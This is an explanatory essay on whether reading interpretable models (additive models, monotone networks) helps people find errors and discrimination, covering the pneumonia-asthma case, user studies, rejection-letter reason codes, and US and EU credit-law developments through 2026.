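The best-known case of people finding a dangerous pattern by reading a model also involved misleading records. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced if-then rules, including the asthma pattern that Lipton retells. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the model might have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher.

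The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as removing that input, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home too. The researchers preferred logistic regression, where anyone can change the weight on asthma by hand.

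Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with ten pair terms on the project's records of 14,199 patients. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. They describe repairing the term by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift everyone's predictions up or down.

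By then Caruana and colleagues knew to look at asthma, but reading the model also showed them that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. The original project had not noticed this, and they suspect the same cause as for asthma. These two findings are stronger evidence that reading a model helps people find errors, because they were not looking for them. A monotonicity constraint could have prevented all three errors, but only if someone had thought to list all three conditions in advance.

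The readers needed medical knowledge, because the shape of a curve alone doesn't show that it is wrong. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer and needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but loan officers have no comparable knowledge of how many points an applicant should lose for living in South.

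### Equally accurate models with different curves

A reader also depends on which model someone happened to train. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine ways of training an additive model on ten datasets. (GAM is short for generalised additive model.) Four of the methods matter most here:

- The explainable boosting machine takes the inputs in turn, so each input gets a chance to explain the remaining error.
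- A "best-first" version always picks the input that reduces the error most, so it tends to rely on fewer inputs.
- Splines produce smooth curves.
- The fused lasso penalises jumps, which makes for long flat stretches.

The other five were two versions of XGBoost, limited to trees with a single split, and three kinds of logistic regression.

The four methods were about equally accurate on the records of 6,172 Broward County defendants, with AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%, but they showed different effects of race. The splines showed a strong effect, while the best-first model, which was the most accurate, showed almost none. Someone who chose the most accurate model would therefore have seen little sign of racial bias. For a defendant's length of stay, the splines showed a steep rise in risk and the fused lasso showed no effect. On census data about income, the best-first model showed little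 effect of race or sex, and the ordinary explainable boosting machine showed more.

The bank whose loan officers took ten points off for members of group B shows how this can happen. Suppose the bank trains an additive model on both income and group. Income alone explains 89% of the variation in the officers' scores, so a best-first method starts there, and income absorbs part of the penalty. The result depends on what training does next:

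| Training | Points per $1,000 of income | Points taken off for group B | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only, then stop | 1.25 | 0 | 89% |
| Income, then group once | 1.25 | 7.5 | 97% |
| Both in turn until no error remains | 1.00 | 10 | 100% |

In the first row, the group column was available, but the model is the same as if the bank had deleted it. A reader who sees no effect of group is right that the model doesn't use group directly, but may miss that it now applies part of the penalty through income.

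Chang and colleagues also found that sparse models can predict worse for small groups. On the census data, the best-first model's loss (a measure of error in predicted probabilities) was 5% higher than the ordinary version's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". On the Broward County data, it was 0.5% higher overall and 6% higher for Asian defendants, though there were only 31 of them. The sparse model did better for the 11 Native Americans.

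Smooth curves can hide the effects of human decisions. In intensive care records, tree-based models showed dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. Splines smoothed these dips away. In his slides, Caruana advises readers to watch for jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human or policy effects.

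Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models, especially the explainable boosting machine and XGBoost, and think models that use many inputs are better for revealing possible bias. They concede that there is no easy way to judge which curves are causally right. Their ranking also counts using many inputs as a merit in itself, so their recommendation is partly circular.

They tested no neural networks, but Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) argue in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that flexible networks make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with seven inputs, of which only the first, fifth and sixth directly affected the outcome. An additive network trained on those three had a typical error of 0.528. They had generated the fifth input from the third, and when they used the third in its place, the error was 0.539. Either set of curves would look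 like a complete explanation. They therefore suggest showing experts several good models instead of one. An auditor could likewise compare the lender's postcode curve across several good models, and be suspicious if its size changed a lot.

### Whether a clear model helps people catch mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested what ordinary people do with a readable model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two or eight inputs, and its weights were either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, apart from one unusual apartment, so only the presentation differed.

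In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

To test whether people correct a model's mistakes, the experiment used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country gave the same result.

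Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. When 1,000 new participants had to estimate every price before seeing the model, the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. It returned in the last experiment, with 800 people, but not among those warned that the apartment was unusual. A lender could similarly have loan officers judge a file before they see the score, and could flag unusual applicants.

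The experiments are only indirect evidence about discrimination, because they involved one simple model and a mistake about an apartment. Reading the model did not help the people who were using it to decide a case, but it did help the researchers find its weaknesses. They knew which apartments would fool the model because they had read its weights, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box.

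### Studies that ask people to notice unfairness

More recent studies have examined bias directly. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people, most of them not experts, a model's decisions on seven loan applicants. The model was a set of boosted trees with five inputs, including sex, and approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw the decisions explained in one of several displays. Where possible, the displays used the same underlying figures, so the results reflect how the explanations were displayed more than how accurate SHAP or LIME is.

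People who understood the model better saw more bias in it and trusted it less. People perceived the least bias with a display that had a separate plot for each input, showing how the prediction would change if only that input changed. This is close to what a reader of an additive model sees. Perceived bias averaged 10.5 with this display, compared with 15.0 with a SHAP display that showed each input's contribution as part of a single bar. People also understood the separate plots much less well than most of the other displays, though they were tested on which input mattered most, which such plots don't show explicitly. Adding exact figures to the plots improved understanding by 0.68 standard deviations but raised perceived bias by only 0.22.

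A model's inputs can mislead people about whether it discriminates. Some participants considered a model discriminatory because sex was among its inputs, even though it had been trained to treat the sexes equally. The same people might accept a model that uses postcode as a proxy, because nothing in its list of inputs would alarm them.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a cruder model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy was less impressive than it sounds. Each of 83 participants saw eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and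 a third also saw charts of the candidate's characteristics and profiles of similar candidates. All the additional information was true, but none of it showed how the model decided.

The third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or sex, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the full rule. A rule list would have shown it in one line, so the study supports Rudin's view that people should see the model itself. The study also gives designers of readable models a reason for caution, because people could miss the one curve that matters among twenty accurate ones.

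Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard that shows people a job-matching program's outcomes for different groups instead of a model. They tested it on 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers. When asked to choose an attribute and name its most disadvantaged group, 42 of the 70 answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers (typically "gender" instead of "women"), and 14 were wrong. People who spent longer on the tasks did better, but those who scored higher on a test of how the fairness measures work did not do significantly better. The median score on that test was only 43%, even after using the dashboard. The human resources staff did no better than the job seekers.

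Users can therefore often find the worst-off group in a table of outcomes without understanding much. But finding the group doesn't explain why it does worse, and Verheyden and colleagues warn against relying on users who understand little for harder decisions.

None of these studies tested a monotone network. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) provides the closest evidence on whether knowing an effect's direction helps, from a small experiment on hate speech detection. People identified bias better when explanations showed only how strongly each word influenced the decision than when the same explanations also showed the direction. A monotonicity constraint provides the direction without the strength. One small study of text is weak evidence, but nothing in these experiments suggests that a guarantee about how overdue months affect the decision would help anyone notice a problem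 with postcode.

### Correcting a curve by hand

A reader who finds a problem in an additive model can fix it directly. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for redrawing the model's curves on screen. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it or replace it with the closest monotone curve. The program immediately recalculates accuracy, for everyone or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows whom the edit affects. A change for the oldest patients, for example, affects more women than men. The program keeps a history so that others can see and reverse each edit.

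A physician on the team used the program on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped for body temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. Seven data scientists who tried the program found it easy to use, but that doesn't show that their edits would make a model fairer.

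An edit changes only the chosen term. If someone sets the pneumonia model's asthma term to zero, a patient with asthma and chronic lung disease still gets a lower predicted risk because of the lung disease. Likewise, in the bank example, deleting the group term removes the whole penalty only if training continued until no error remained. In the version that used group once, a quarter of the penalty remains in the income term.

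Deleting terms from a trained model can still help. *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) describes a model of the Broward County data in which the race terms had a large effect. Removing them after training reduced the measured disparate impact for every racial group. Retraining without the protected column can achieve much less. In a simulation in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), sex and working hours were closely related, and retraining without sex did not change the predictions at all. Deleting every term that involved sex from the original model removed the direct effect of sex and kept the effect of working hours. For the same reason, Tan and colleagues deliberately include race and sex when they train an additive copy of a black box.

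### Which auditors are likely to benefit

Reading is most useful to an auditor who also has the group labels. In an additive model, the auditor can average each curve over the members of each group, and the differences add up exactly to the gap in average scores. For the lender's additive model, these are the averages over the ten applicants:

| Curve | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
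| Income | −1.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Months overdue | −2.6 | +2.6 | −5.2 |
| Postcode | +4.8 | −4.8 | +9.6 |
| Total | +1.2 | −1.2 | +2.4 |

An auditor who compared only the average scores would find a gap of 2.4 points and might ignore it. The curves alone would show that living in South lowers a score by 16 points, but not whom this affects. Using both the averages and the curves, the auditor can see that group B's better finances give it an advantage of 7.2 points, which postcode more than cancels. A monotone network has no separate curves to average, because the effect of postcode can differ from one applicant to the next.

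A large model is hard to check for discrimination by reading alone. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each patient, they list the few terms with the largest effects, which helps a doctor understand that patient's score. Hundreds of small effects could together put a group at a disadvantage without any of them appearing near the top of a patient's list. Comparing average scores between groups would reveal that disadvantage.

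The auditors best placed to benefit are therefore a lender's own compliance staff, or a regulator with the power to demand the model and data on race. They have time to compare several versions of the model and ask someone who knows how the records were made. A loan officer with only a few minutes for one file is in much the same position as the people who overlooked the third bathroom.

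## What the law asks for and how lenders use restricted networks

American law entitles rejected applicants to reasons, although they don't see the lender's curves or group averages. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, first passed in 1974, forbids discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to disclose its principal reasons, which the industry calls reason codes. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the law firm Skadden (2024) points out that, according to the official commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be specific and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", in words that the CFPB quoted in 2023.

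### Calculating reasons from a monotone score

A monotone network makes one way of finding the reasons simple. The lender takes the rejected applicant's file, replaces one input with its best possible value, and sees how far the score rises:

gain from input i = f(x with xᵢ at its best value) − f(x).

It does this for each input in turn and reports those with the largest gains.

In an unrestricted network, the best value may be absurd. The lender's original network scored Dora above Carl, although she had more overdue months. Suppose it has a similar quirk in South, where Ivo lives, and the lender trains a second network that is monotone in income and overdue months. These invented scores are for people with Ivo's income and postcode:

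| Months overdue | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 50 | 44 | 38 | 45 | 57 | 40 |
| Monotone network | 52 | 46 | 40 | 38 | 37 | 30 |

Ivo is two months overdue, so both networks refuse him. His gains are:

| Input replaced | Original network | Monotone network |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | +23 (North) | +20 (North) |
| Income | +15 ($52,000) | +15 ($52,000) |
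| Months overdue | +19 (four months) | +12 (none) |

In the original network, overdue months are the second most important reason because Ivo has too few of them. The letter would presumably mention only "months overdue", and Ivo would conclude that he should clear them. That would gain him only 12 points, less than a higher income would, so the order of the reasons is misleading too. If the lender always used zero as the best value instead, the method would never give overdue months as a reason for refusing someone with four months overdue, because that person would have 57 points and lose 7 by clearing the debt.

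In the monotone network, the best value of a constrained input is at the same end of its range for everyone, and no gain can be negative. Postcode has no fixed direction, so the lender has to try both values. Postcode is the main reason, and an accurate letter would have to tell Ivo so.

The lender still has choices that affect the letter. If it set the best income at $500,000 instead of $52,000, the gain from income might overtake the gain from postcode. The official commentary avoids such extremes by using averages. One method it accepts is to report the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can disagree, as the lender's additive model shows for Gus, who has 55 points and needs 60:

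| Input | Gus's points | Gain from the best value | Shortfall from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +4 | 5 | none |
| Months overdue | +3 | 6 | none |
| Postcode | −8 | 16 | 8 |

Any one of the three improvements would have got Gus the loan, but only his postcode is worse than average. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar, so a lender that uses best values should check how often the two lists differ.

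The method can also find no reasons when the score is monotone. Suppose a score is the lower of two marks, one for income and one for payment record, and an applicant has 40 on both. Improving either mark alone leaves the score at 40, so both gains are zero. Starting from a perfect file works better here, because replacing either perfect mark with the applicant's own lowers the score from 100 to 40, so both count as reasons. Shapley values average the effect of each change over every order in which the marks could be changed. For constrained inputs in a monotone network, these methods never give opposite answers about whether a worse value helped or hurt the applicant, though they may rank the reasons differently. In an additive model, they give identical figures.

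### Equifax's NeuroDecision

Equifax, one of the largest American credit bureaus, sells monotone networks under the name NeuroDecision and advertises that they can produce reason codes. The company says its method removes negative paths through the network. A path leads from an input through one unit in each layer to the score, and it is negative if the product of the weights along it is negative. Raising the input can then lower the score, as in the two-unit example of certification.

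The score cannot fall as income rises if no path from income to the score has a negative product of weights and no unit's output falls when its total rises. The slope is then a sum of terms that are all zero or more, whichever units are active. This condition is looser than a ban on negative weights, because two negative weights on the same path have a positive product.

Equifax sells the restricted networks that it compared with unrestricted models, so its results are weak evidence of how much the restrictions reduce accuracy. Koklev's tests were independent but covered only trees.

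### Federal guidance on reasons from complex models

For three years, federal guidance gave lenders a reason to be wary of networks they could not explain. In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. A second circular, in 2023, covered the sample forms lenders use to give these reasons. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

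The duty to give reasons is still in force. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the notices among the provisions that the 2026 rule did not change. But lenders now have little official guidance on applying the duty to a network. Skadden noted in 2024 that the commentary on choosing reasons from a credit score had not changed materially in more than 20 years.

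Liput (2026) describes a new CFPB circular (2026-03, dated May 5, 2026) in the trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*. The circular would restore the earlier position, but the description is so close to the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have confused the two. Either way, the binding duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

### The dispute over disparate impact in credit

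The CFPB's rule of April 22, 2026 changed a different part of Regulation B and took effect on July 21. Since 1977 the regulation had contained an "effects test", its term for disparate impact. The new version states that the Act does not provide for such a test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* stresses that disparate treatment is still illegal.

The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB and the National Fair Housing Alliance read that phrase differently. The CFPB maintains that the Act does not permit effects-based claims, unlike statutes such as the Fair Housing Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The Alliance argues the opposite in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). It points out that the Supreme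 Court used the same phrase in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the employment case from which the effects test comes, and that Congress had that case in mind when it wrote the credit law. It also points out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination.

The Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed that complaint in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, test lenders' models for discrimination and report losing work because of the rule. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, some lenders are already paying for less testing of outcomes.

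The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the legal battle as ongoing. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading. Courts no longer have to defer to that reading since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision.

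Borrowers can still challenge outcomes under other laws. For mortgages and other home loans, NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs in the second suit, points to the Fair Housing Act. However, the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. For car loans and credit cards, borrowers depend on state law.

New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction from the CFPB. In December 2025 it adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule on September 3, 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association objects that a challenger can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful, while the lender has to prove that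 no less discriminatory alternative exists. It also argues that the surest way to comply would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero reported them.

The first objection is somewhat convincing, because the choice of population can create or remove a gap, as it did in the audit of the lender's ten applicants. The last objection is less convincing, because a lender can compare several equally accurate models and choose the one with the smallest gap without using race in the decision about any applicant. A court might still regard choosing a model this way as race-conscious.

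Colorado's new AI law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, focuses on explanations. In May 2026 it replaced the state's broader 2024 law and dropped the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programs, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Companies will have to tell people in advance that they use an automated tool and, after an adverse outcome, explain the tool's role and offer meaningful human review (DLA Piper, 2026). *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has adopted the detailed rules, which extend to loan servicing and debt collection.

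### Intentions, inputs and outcomes

The CFPB's rule has moved federal credit regulation from outcomes towards intentions. As long as the rule stands, federal law gives less weight to a model's outcomes for car loans and credit cards, but not for mortgages. How a model uses its inputs matters mainly as evidence of what somebody intended, because the rule covers a proxy only if someone intended it as one. The lender's network scores Gus 16 points below Ben because of a pattern it learned from old files, and nobody intended that result. An auditor could measure exactly how the network uses postcode and still have no case under the rule.

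This could discourage lenders from restricting their models, because people choose restrictions and usually write them down. If a lender requires that more years at the same address never lower the score, a plaintiff can ask who proposed the rule and look for emails about immigrants. No such record would exist if a network had learned the same pattern from data. Studying a model can also create evidence. A lender that examines its postcode curve, knows who lives in South and keeps the curve has made a choice, although knowing about a harm is not the same as intending it.

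Supervisors are still interested in proxies. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### Bank supervision after SR 11-7

For fifteen years, the main American guidance on how banks should manage their models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. One of the other regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining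 credit scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

The guidance applies to ordinary neural networks but not to generative AI, AI agents, or fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It therefore probably wouldn't apply to the lender's handwritten rule about income and overdue months, but it probably would apply to a similar list that CORELS had learned from data.

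The regulators treat complexity as a source of risk, though their guidance doesn't require a restricted model. They also recommend documenting a model's assumptions and the qualitative judgements behind it. A list of monotonicity constraints, with a reason for each, would fit this recommendation well. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the regulators suggest measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models.

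Where a design relies heavily on expert judgement, they recommend testing that judgement against real outcomes. A proof of monotonicity can't replace this test, because it shows only that the network follows the chosen directions. Koklev's method of comparing models with and without constraints, and with the directions reversed, would be more useful for checking whether the directions are right.

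### Explanations under European law

European law gives people a right to ask how an automated decision came about. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

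Giving Ivo all 353 numbers in the lender's network would therefore fail the test. The table of his gains is much closer to what the Court suggested, and the lender could produce one for any network it can query. Monotonicity makes the table safer to act on. If Ivo learns that clearing both overdue months would add 12 points, he can be sure that clearing only one will not lower his score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with significant adverse effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may matter most where a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score.

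Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay implementation of the Act. A delay would not affect the Court's ruling, which rests on data protection law that has applied since 2018.

### What a proof of monotonicity would establish

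None of these laws requires a lender to use a restricted network. A lender can try to meet its duties with an unrestricted model and a good explanation tool, such as one of the SHAP tools that did better in Blattner and Spiess's tests.

An older provision of Regulation B comes closest to a compulsory constraint. It allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, but not to treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than the younger age group it favours most. If an additive model gave 9 points at age 45 and 6 at age 65, the lender would have to raise the points for age to at least 9 from age 62 onwards. In an unrestricted network, the effect of age can vary from one applicant to the next, so the lender would have to check every combination of the other inputs or leave age out.

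If a rejected applicant claims that the lender's model penalised her for clearing a debt, a proof that the score never falls when the number of overdue months falls is a strong answer. But the lender would also have to show that it was using the certified weights on the day of the decision, and that the rest of its system preserves the guarantee. For example, if the lender sends everyone who earns more than $40,000 to a second network with stricter scores, a raise from $39,000 to $41,000 could lower an applicant's score, even though both networks are monotone in income.

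The proof would also support the direction of each reason in a rejection letter that is based on a constrained input. It would not show that the letter gives the main reasons, because the order of the reasons depends on the method and the best values that the lender chose.

In a discrimination case, the proof would be much less useful. Gus and Ben have the same income and payment record, so a guarantee about those inputs doesn't explain why only Ben got the loan. In a disparate-impact case over a mortgage, a lender might offer the proof as part of its business-need defence, arguing that income and overdue months affect the model's decisions in sensible directions. The plaintiff could respond by presenting another monotone model that predicts repayment just as well and has a smaller gap between groups.
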